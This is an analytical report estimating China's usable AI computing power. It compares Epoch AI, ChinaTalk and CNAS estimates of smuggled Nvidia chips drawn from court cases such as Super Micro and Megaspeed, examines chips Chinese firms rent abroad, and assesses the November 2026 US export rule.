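A speed test on a single chip doesn't measure how well thousands of them work together. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Chinese developers have since trained large models on Chinese hardware, as Meituan did with LongCat 2.0, so DeepSeek's failure is no longer a fair test of what the chips can do, but it shows that a discount based on raw speed may be too small for training.

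As with the H20, the H100e understates how useful Huawei's newest chips are for running finished models. The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed but similar memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 will together have as much memory bandwidth as 300,000 H100s, but only as much arithmetic speed as about 120,000.

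## Estimating smuggled chips from court cases and reporting

Smuggled chips also add to China's stock, but no company reports them as sales to China. The $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records suggests that smuggling is extensive, but it can't show how many chips were involved. Analysts therefore start from the schemes that prosecutors, journalists and researchers have uncovered, then guess how many others there are. The published intervals for smuggling through 2025 run from about 194,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of the schemes has been uncovered.

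### Court cases

American prosecutors can seize messages, invoices and shipping records, so an indictment often gives dates, values and routes that outsiders could not otherwise get. Its claims remain accusations until a defendant pleads guilty or a jury reaches a verdict. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published on November 17.

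Many of the cases are small, and some of the schemes failed. In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, Gerut (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake real-estate company to send 400 A100s, equivalent to only about 126 H100s, to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The authorities stopped two other shipments in the same case. Another group allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled chips, but a company's compliance checks blocked the purchase. At eight chips per server, including that order would wrongly add 4,800 chips to an estimate of smuggling.

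### Sellers inside China

Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so brokers there advertise openly. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and reached 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

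Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), ran their own search. On three Chinese websites they found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual banned chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for the others. Applying those averages to every listing gives:

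57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This is probably how they arrived at their figure of around 100,000 chips in stock in December 2024. They call the data patchy and likely unreliable. Only some listings on one of the sites, Baidu Tieba, mentioned stock, and a seller can claim chips that don't exist or that another broker is also offering. But the largest deals probably never appear on a public website. The listings are therefore good evidence that a market exists, but they don't reliably measure its size.

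Smugglers have described in interviews how the chips reach these sellers. In one case The Information investigated, a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data center so that the chips would be in place if Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later.

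### Chinese procurement records

Chinese public institutions publish some of their purchases. C4ADS searched these records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

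C4ADS also used trade data to trace 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. That is roughly the price of one eight-chip server, so all 50 may have contained only about 400 chips.

These numbers are tiny compared with any national estimate, but the procurement records are unusually strong evidence that banned chips reached Chinese users, because the buyers reported the purchases. Private companies, unlike these buyers, don't have to publish their purchases, and they presumably buy far more chips than universities do.

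### The Super Micro case

The largest American case concerns servers from Super Micro, a California company that builds them around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, and the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia before brokers repackaged them and sent them on.

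The defendants allegedly fooled auditors with "dummy" servers, using a hair dryer to transfer serial-number labels. The indictment alleges that during an inspection in December 2025, Sun lied to a Commerce Department officer about servers that had already gone to China, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

The $2.5 billion is the value of the Southeast Asian company's purchases in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors gave a specific value for only some of the servers that reached China, about $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Converge Digest, a technology news site. But they also allege that the buyer lacked the capacity to use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the April report behind the group's smuggling estimate, therefore treats $1.25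 billion to $2.5 billion as the plausible range for the value of the servers that reached China.

Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips (141,000 H100e), half of them B200s. With the same mix, $510 million would have bought about 16,000 chips (29,000 H100e).

Electricity demand provides some physical evidence for the higher figures. Grunewald cites reports that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm, and calculates that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data-center capacity. At 1,500 watts per chip, 80,000 chips would need 120 megawatts. One little-known company is unlikely to have been running all of them in Thailand.

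Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that a diversion scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many of the servers reached China.

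### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, is a much less certain case. Bloomberg found that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

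Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not publish a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A missing chip may not have been smuggled, since it could be waiting in a warehouse or on its way to a data center.

Some later reporting weakens Nvidia's account. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarizes several of Bloomberg's findings:

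- Nvidia gave US officials a list of eight data-center operators whose sites it had checked, but two of them said they weren't holding any Megaspeed equipment.
- Nvidia gave officials a count of the chips that its partners had sold to Megaspeed, and the count was 50,000 too low.
- Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company.

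None of this shows that a chip reached China. The GB300s arrived in Malaysia and could still be there. But the findings suggest that Nvidia did not reliably know what Megaspeed owned, so Nvidia's assurance that the chips are all in place deserves less weight than a full published inventory would. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case are another reason to check serial numbers, although nobody seems to have accused Megaspeed of staging an inspection.

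The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean officials in June 2025. The US Department of Justice now leads a criminal investigation. As of November 11, 2026, no charges had been reported against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware, and the company has announced an inventory audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

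### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI makes two estimates of smuggling through 2025 and blends them. The diversion estimate starts outside China, with a list of alleged cases in which chips left their legal supply chain:

| Case | Chips | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press investigations |
| Ten other cases | about 28,000 | about 28,000 | Court cases and press investigations |
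| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

The first two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed. The columns don't add up exactly because the entries are rounded.

Epoch AI then makes three adjustments. It allows for uncertainty about how many chips reached China in each case, with a range of half to all of the Super Micro servers and anywhere from zero to 50,000 of the missing Megaspeed chips. It discounts the whole list for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that about 80% of it is accurate. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that appears in the known cases:

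smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China × accuracy ÷ detection rate

The full model is a Monte Carlo simulation, but a simplified version shows how it behaves. Taking the middle of each range gives about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 56,000 for Megaspeed. Adding 28,000 for the other cases makes 190,000, and an accuracy of 80% reduces that to 152,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

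| Detection rate | Calculation | Smuggled through 2025, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 152,000 ÷ 0.10 | 1,520,000 |
| 25% | 152,000 ÷ 0.25 | 608,000 |
| 60% | 152,000 ÷ 0.60 | 253,000 |
| 80% | 152,000 ÷ 0.80 | 190,000 |

These results are close to the full model's median of about 530,000 H100e and its 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### Why the detection rate matters most

The total depends far more on the detection rate than on any other input. Lowering the rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight. With the rate fixed at 25%, raising the accuracy from 61% to 94%, Epoch AI's full range, increases the total only from 464,000 to 714,000 H100e. The destination of Megaspeed's missing chips matters somewhat more. The total is 429,000 H100e if none of them went to China and 784,000 if all of them did, because the model adds several unknown cases for every known one.

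The uncertainty is also lopsided. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, which averages 25%. Those two rates give totals of 1.52 million and 380,000, which average 950,000. A rate of exactly 25% would give only 608,000. This is why Epoch AI's interval extends much further above its median than below it.

Epoch AI gives two different 90% intervals for the detection rate. The main text gives 10 to 80%, with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10 to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The difference barely affects the middle or top of the estimate, but in the simplified version the lower bound is about 190,000 with the wider interval and 253,000 with the narrower one. The full model's lower bound of 180,000 seems to fit the wider interval better, but other inputs also vary, so the published results don't show for certain which interval Epoch AI used.

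The median comes partly from research on other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and argues that these crimes are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching one offender can expose years of earlier transactions. The Super Micro case fits this argument because one indictment covered two years of purchases.

The rate could well be lower. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, the Bureau of Industry and Security had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Investigations also take years to produce charges, as a defense lawyer told Gerut, so many schemes from 2025 may still be secret. But the rate could also be higher, because the biggest schemes need the most servers, power and paperwork, which makes them harder to hide. If a few giant schemes moved most of the chips, prosecutors and journalists could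 miss hundreds of small smugglers and still find most of the smuggled computing power.

Investigators could use serial numbers to measure the detection rate directly. If they took a representative sample of banned chips in China and traced 40% to schemes they already knew about, the detection rate would be about 40%. This comparison isn't possible without serial numbers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China in about three months of 2025, and often mentioned Super Micro servers, but Epoch AI can't tell how much of this hardware belonged to the scheme in the indictment.

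### Estimating from the sellers' side

The resale estimate avoids the detection rate by starting with the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips that each sells in a year. Epoch AI takes both ranges for 2024 from Grunewald and Fist:

- **Sellers:** 38 to 150, or roughly half to double the 70 distributors that The Wall Street Journal found.
- **Chips per seller:** 204 to 12,000 a year, based on reported sales of between 17 and 1,000 a month.

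The geometric mean of each range's low and high ends is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller. Multiplying them gives 120,000 chips for 2024. The two low ends give fewer than 8,000 chips and the two high ends give 1.8 million, though both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

In Epoch AI's model, volumes vary from seller to seller, but sellers also share good and bad years. If each seller's volume were drawn separately at random, high and low values would mostly cancel out and the total would look far too certain. Using one randomly drawn average for all sellers would make the range unrealistically wide.

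For 2025, it widens its range for the number of sellers to 20 to 200, because journalists published fewer counts that year. It also allows for much larger sellers from April to July, when the United States had banned the H20 and one company reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of smuggled chips. It assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers that journalists could find, and scales up the total to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

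The 82% is a guess about sales nobody has seen, so this method still has the detection problem, though less obviously. It can also count chips twice. If one broker sells 500 chips to another, who then resells them, the method counts 1,000 chips even though only 500 entered the country.

### The blended estimate

Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The resulting headline figure is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

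The median is closer to the resale estimate's 700,000 than to the diversion estimate's 530,000, despite the weighting, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values. The model averages a random draw from each, and one high draw is enough to pull the average up. The median of these averages is therefore higher than a weighted average of the two medians.

Averaging also makes the interval narrower. The blend's lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound of either estimate. This would be reasonable if the two methods had independent errors, but they partly rely on the same reports, and three of the larger press cases appear in both. The lower bound is therefore less secure than a 90% interval suggests, and the diversion estimate alone allows for 180,000.

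### How independent the three models are

Grunewald and Fist estimated smuggling for 2024, ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025, and Epoch AI covered both years:

| Period | Earlier model, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), Grunewald and Fist | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

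Grunewald and Fist estimated the number of smuggled chips rather than their computing power, with a median of around 140,000. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e, because about a third of the chips in their CNAS model were older A100s. Epoch AI's conversion would lower ChinaTalk's two-year total from 452,000 to about 415,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk calculates its interval for the two years combined by adding the ends of the annual intervals, 17,500 + 176,000 at the bottom and 780,000 + 565,000 at the top. That is right only if smuggling was at the same extreme in both years. If the errors were independent, the combined interval would be narrower.

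Much of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from their assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count as about 2.5 H100e each. Counting chips instead of H100e, its estimate for that year is 280,000, compared with ChinaTalk's 216,000.

The rough agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right, because they share sources. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI takes its seller counts and sales volumes from CNAS, and thanks both CNAS authors and ChinaTalk's analyst for feedback. All three also rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the most independent part, but its biggest entry, Super Micro, also influenced ChinaTalk's estimate.

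Smuggling estimates have been revised substantially before. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a median estimate of 12,500 chips smuggled in 2024 if China made a concerted effort. Less than two years later, their estimate for the same year was eleven times as high.

The CNAS model may also have underestimated large schemes. It considers two smuggling routes, one through many small shell companies and the other through a few cloud providers that buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40 to 99% of them to China. Grunewald and Fist gave the cloud route only about a 20% chance of having operated in 2024. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations, which dominate Epoch AI's list, each involve a single buyer on roughly the scale of those cloud providers.

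### Revising the estimates after new cases

After the Super Micro indictment, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. A large new case can reasonably raise the minimum, but a model that allows for undetected smuggling should already include some of the chips in the case. Adding the whole case to the old total would count those chips twice.

The same problem applies to reports published since Epoch AI's estimate in April 2026. Several are too small to change the estimate much. Constantin mentions a California man charged in October with sending $300 million of servers to China, which would be almost 10,000 chips at the average price in the Super Micro case. Singapore has charged an executive over 917 servers, or about 7,300 chips if each held eight, but some of these may already be in Epoch AI's list under other Singaporean cases. Moonshot's alleged rental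 in Qingyang involved only about 256 chips.

Sun's guilty plea makes the existing Super Micro entry more credible, as does Taiwan's indictment of nine people over alleged exports of AI servers to China, reported in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The evidence on Megaspeed is more mixed, and Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 smuggled chips still seems reasonable.

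One allegation is large enough to change the total. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, moving about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The report relies on two people who know the executive. It is unclear how many of these chips were also among Megaspeed's purchases, or whether all of them moved before the end of 2025.

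If Epoch AI treated this report as it treated Megaspeed, it would allow for anything from zero to 240,000 chips. Counting each chip as one H100e and ignoring overlap, the middle value is 120,000, or 96,000 after the discount for accuracy. That would raise the known compute in the simplified calculation from 152,000 to 248,000 H100e. There are two ways to continue:

- **Keep the detection rate at 25%:** the total rises from 608,000 to 992,000 H100e.
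- **Keep the total at 608,000:** the detection rate rises from 25% to 41%.

The first option assumes that the new report reveals nothing about how much smuggling the model already included, while the second assumes that the model had correctly allowed for all of it. The truth is probably in between, which supports a moderate upward revision. The case for raising the lower bound is stronger, because a total of 290,000 H100e would leave little room for both the known cases and even half of the chips in the new allegation. But an account from two unnamed people is much weaker evidence than an indictment, and shipping records or charges would justify a bigger change.

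## Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese developer can use a banned chip by renting it in another country instead of smuggling it into China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) points out that licenses for Nvidia's H200 reportedly allow each Chinese customer at most 75,000 chips. When King wrote in May, there was no limit on how many of the more powerful Blackwell chips the same customer could rent.

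### How renting works

A developer in Beijing can train a model on Blackwell chips in Malaysia by signing a contract with the cloud company that owns them, uploading its code and training data, controlling the training run from its office, and downloading the finished model. Small customers may rent by the hour, but large ones often reserve capacity years ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects much of the computing power planned in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years.

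In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. That is $80,000 per chip, more than twice the average price in the Super Micro case, so the contract probably runs for several years.

Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia servers in data centers outside China. ByteDance has used Nvidia chips inside the United States, according to Gardizy in *China's Nvidia Loophole*. In November 2026, Hess wrote in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was reportedly trying to rent chips from European neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies focused on AI.

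### Why it was generally legal

US export rules treated buying chips differently from renting them. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), confirms that advanced chips need a license if they are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if they are shipped to another country. ByteDance therefore could not buy Blackwells for its own data center in Malaysia without a license.

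But an American or Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion from January 2009, in which the bureau concluded that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The bureau repeated this position in 2014. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* quotes Nvidia as saying that the rules allowed such clouds "by design".

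Renting can be hard to distinguish from owning. Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, which rented chips to it, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Grunewald says it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. The bureau may be less sure than before that the older deals were legal. Morrison Foerster says the bureau's November 2026 rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies.

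### Why there are so few records

Renting leaves almost no trace in the records that analysts use for other chips, because customs data and building permits don't show who uses the chips. The cloud company reports revenue without listing its customers' nationalities, and the Chinese company may report the rent as an ordinary operating cost.

Most of the evidence on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad comes from leaks, company announcements and public institutions' tenders for computing power. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Large private customers such as ByteDance account for much more of the total computing power rented.

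The US government apparently lacked a good count too. In August 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the bureau was only starting to map where Chinese companies rented chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

### ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1,026,000 H100e abroad in spring 2026, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. In outline, its simulation works like this:

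rented compute = (dedicated clusters + capacity at other data centers) × multiplier for undiscovered access

The dedicated clusters are those that Chinese companies have arranged for their own use, mostly in Southeast Asia. The largest uncertainty concerns a site that Oracle and ByteDance are developing in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk also gives ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in the region. The range for INF Tech, a smaller Chinese AI company, is narrower because its chip counts are confirmed. For data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, ChinaTalk relied on tenders and other reports.

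The Johor site could account for most of the total. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer and suggested that their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents. If that cluster is the Johor site, it would have about 625,000 H100e when full, or 61% of ChinaTalk's median. An estimate for any month therefore depends heavily on how much of that campus Oracle has finished, which satellite images could help show.

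The multiplier works like the detection rate for smuggling turned upside down. A multiplier of 1.5 means that researchers have found two-thirds of the rented compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the known projects come to 700,000 H100e:

| Multiplier | Share already found | Total, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 840,000 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 1,050,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 1,400,000 |
| 4 | 25% | 2,800,000 |

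The last row uses Epoch AI's median detection rate for smuggling. This rate is probably too low for rentals, because renting was legal and the biggest clusters are hard to hide. But small rentals could easily go unnoticed. ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for chips, but doesn't know how many neoclouds agreed.

ChinaTalk's figure also includes chips that Chinese companies could rent but that American companies might be using instead, so the amount Chinese companies were using at any one time was probably lower.

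### King's lower and upper bounds

King does not use a simulation. Her lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, adds up what journalists and companies have reported that China rents. Her upper bound, about 9 million, starts from all the major AI chips sold and removes those that Chinese companies could not rent:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies without cloud services | 16 million |
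| Remove compute set aside for American frontier laboratories | 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

The upper bound is so high because it assumes that Chinese companies rent every chip left on the commercial market, leaving none for the banks, universities and start-ups that use them now. Nobody has reported anything close to this, and King herself calls the figure outsized. It is best read as the size of the market in which Chinese rentals are hidden. ChinaTalk's median would be about 11% of that market, and the top of its range would be 20%. An error of one percentage point in China's share would change the estimate by 90,000 H100e.

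King thinks the true number is probably around 670,000 if the reports are accurate. This seems too low as a central estimate, because it excludes deals that nobody has reported. The true number could still be lower, because reports often give a data center's planned capacity, and a planned cluster may open late or never.

If 670,000 is a fair count of the known deals, ChinaTalk's median implies a multiplier of about 1.5, which is a reasonable guess for a legal market. The two estimates draw on many of the same press reports, so their rough agreement is weak evidence of how much those reports missed.

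### Training from a distance

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use this compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay as data travels between two places. A commenter replied that latency shouldn't prevent training, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger barrier.

Latency probably doesn't prevent a developer in Beijing from training a model on chips in Johor, roughly 4,500 kilometers away. Light in a fiber-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal takes at least 45 milliseconds to get there and back. That delay would be far too long between chips that constantly exchange results during training, but if all the chips are in the same building in Johor, those exchanges stay inside it. The developer only needs to send instructions and check on progress from Beijing.

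Moving the training data takes longer, but it is manageable. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 35 trillion tokens, or 140 terabytes at about four bytes per token. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry that in about 31 hours. The finished model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 20 minutes to send back.

Companies' behavior also counts against ChinaTalk's claim. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists latency among the problems with renting, along with small allocations, queues and less freedom to customize the system. Still, Tom's Hardware expects that Chinese developers could train their models without much trouble if they rented enough machines.

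A narrower version of ChinaTalk's argument is more convincing. A million H100e spread across Malaysia, Japan and Europe can't easily work together on one training run, because the chips would have to exchange results over long distances. A Chinese company therefore couldn't train as large a model abroad as the total suggests, though it could train a smaller one at each site.

Data-export rules may make chips rented abroad more useful for initial training and for serving foreign customers than for running a chatbot in China. A developer can train on public web pages without sending any Chinese user's data abroad, but improving a model with customers' conversations, or answering questions from users in China, is more likely to involve restricted data.

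### Whether rented chips belong in China's total

A rented chip does the same calculations as an owned one. ForkLog's *Media: Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing* relays a Financial Times report in which staff at iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company under US sanctions, said that renting A100s was expensive but that long-term use was effectively equivalent to ownership. A contract of five to seven years could last as long as the chip does. Leaving out rented chips would also make little sense for the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute.

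The main argument against including these chips in China's total is that China doesn't control them. The United States can put pressure on the owner or the host country, as it did in November 2026, and a Chinese company can't take the chips home when its contract ends. In a serious conflict, Chinese companies could lose access to most of this compute within days, but they would still have the chips in China.

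Sharing is a smaller problem, and an analyst with good records could solve it by counting how long each customer rents the chips. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for one month uses 10,000 at its peak but about 830 on average over the year. The same chips can serve American customers for the other eleven months. Without such records, an analyst counting accessible chips can include the same hardware in both countries' totals.

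Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad belong in an estimate of what Chinese developers can train this year, but not in an estimate of what China could rely on if the United States cut it off. Reporting rented chips on a separate line would let readers make either estimate.

### The November 2026 rule

The license requirement that took effect on November 19 applies when a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data center serving Chinese companies on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts both direct and indirect access, so a supplier shouldn't be able to avoid the requirement by using a middleman. The rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

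The threshold of about 760 H100s applies to a single data center or to several that are networked to work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Some operators could split their Chinese business among small, unconnected sites, which would be less useful for training and even harder for outsiders to count.

The rule also covers changes of use. If a Malaysian data center buys chips for local customers and later wants to rent a large number to Alibaba, it needs a license at that point.

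The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. This could matter a lot for ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system. Outsiders don't know what share of ByteDance's rented chips runs recommender systems, so they can't tell how much of its capacity the rule affects.

#### Identifying customers and reporting them

Data centers must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes this as a requirement to identify end users. But the rule's summary mentions a reporting requirement only for the exemption that lets American companies receive chips in Malaysia and the four other listed countries without a license. The bureau should learn about other large Chinese customers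 from license applications, but only if the data centers apply, and the public may never see the applications.

Earlier proposals went further. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argued that providers should check their customers as banks do. According to Welch (2024), in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, the Biden administration's January 2024 proposal would have applied to American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and would also have covered reports on large training runs. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, supports making cloud companies verify who uses their machines and report it to the federal government. The government could then release a national total without publishing any names, and that total would be far better than any current estimate.

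The new restrictions apply to supplying chips to overseas data centers, so they also don't seem to cover an American company that buys chips and rents them to ByteDance inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but not the Senate, would clarify the bureau's authority over cloud access itself. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

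#### Moonshot's Indonesian deal

The rule had an effect almost immediately. In the week of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese deal, $150 million would pay for about 1,900 chips, or 4,700 H100e. That is six times the rule's threshold but less than 0.5% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented chips.

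The canceled deal is good evidence that the rule can discourage new contracts, but much weaker evidence about its effect on existing ones. A company that already runs its models on rented chips has more to lose by leaving, and its provider can still apply for a license. Moonshot's reported search in Europe will be a harder test of the rule. The rule covers European data centers that serve Chinese companies, but Europe isn't among the five destinations where most chip shipments now need a license, so enforcement there depends much more on whether sellers find out who the final customer is.

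## Adding up the estimates for China and testing them

ChinaTalk's estimates for the four parts of China's usable compute add up to about 2.8 million H100e in spring 2026:

| Part | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 175,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 540,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 1,151,500 |
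| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Sum | 2,842,000 | 1,748,500–4,815,000 | 3,066,500 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e for the total. Like its interval for smuggling, this is the sum of the low ends and of the high ends, so it is probably too wide. If the four errors were independent, they would combine like this:

error in total = √(sum of the squared errors in the parts)

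That gives a range of about 2.2 million to 4.0 million. The true number is probably somewhere in between, because some of the errors are linked. An analyst who underestimates how much goes unreported will be too low on both smuggling and rentals. Other errors cancel out. For example, if Megaspeed's missing chips turn up in Malaysia, China has fewer smuggled chips but may be renting more.

Rented chips contribute the most to the spread, slightly more than smuggled chips, and together the two account for over three-quarters of it. At the top of the range, however, smuggled chips could add 893,000 H100e to the median total, compared with 774,000 for rented chips.

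### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one thing in ChinaTalk's sum and leaves the rest alone:

| Change | Total, H100e |
|---|---|
| None | 2,842,000 |
| Use King's count of reported rentals (670,000) | 2,486,000 |
| Use Epoch AI's smuggling estimate (660,000) | 3,050,000 |
| Discount all Chinese chips by the 910C's shortfall in DeepSeek's tests | 2,645,000 |
| Assume every A100 and A800 has worn out | 2,741,000 |
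| Leave out rented chips | 1,816,000 |
| Add the H200s in mainland China and Hong Kong | 3,482,000 |
| Count each H20 as a full H100 | 4,113,000 |

Replacing one of ChinaTalk's estimates with a rival one changes the total by less than 15%. The last three rows, which are mostly about definitions, change it much more, so analysts could agree on the facts about every chip and still publish totals of 1.8 million and 3.5 million.

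Almost all the chips in the H200 row are the ones held up in Hong Kong. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that several big Chinese internet companies had each received roughly 10,000 H200s. Four such companies would account for all 40,000 that Grunewald thinks have reached the mainland.

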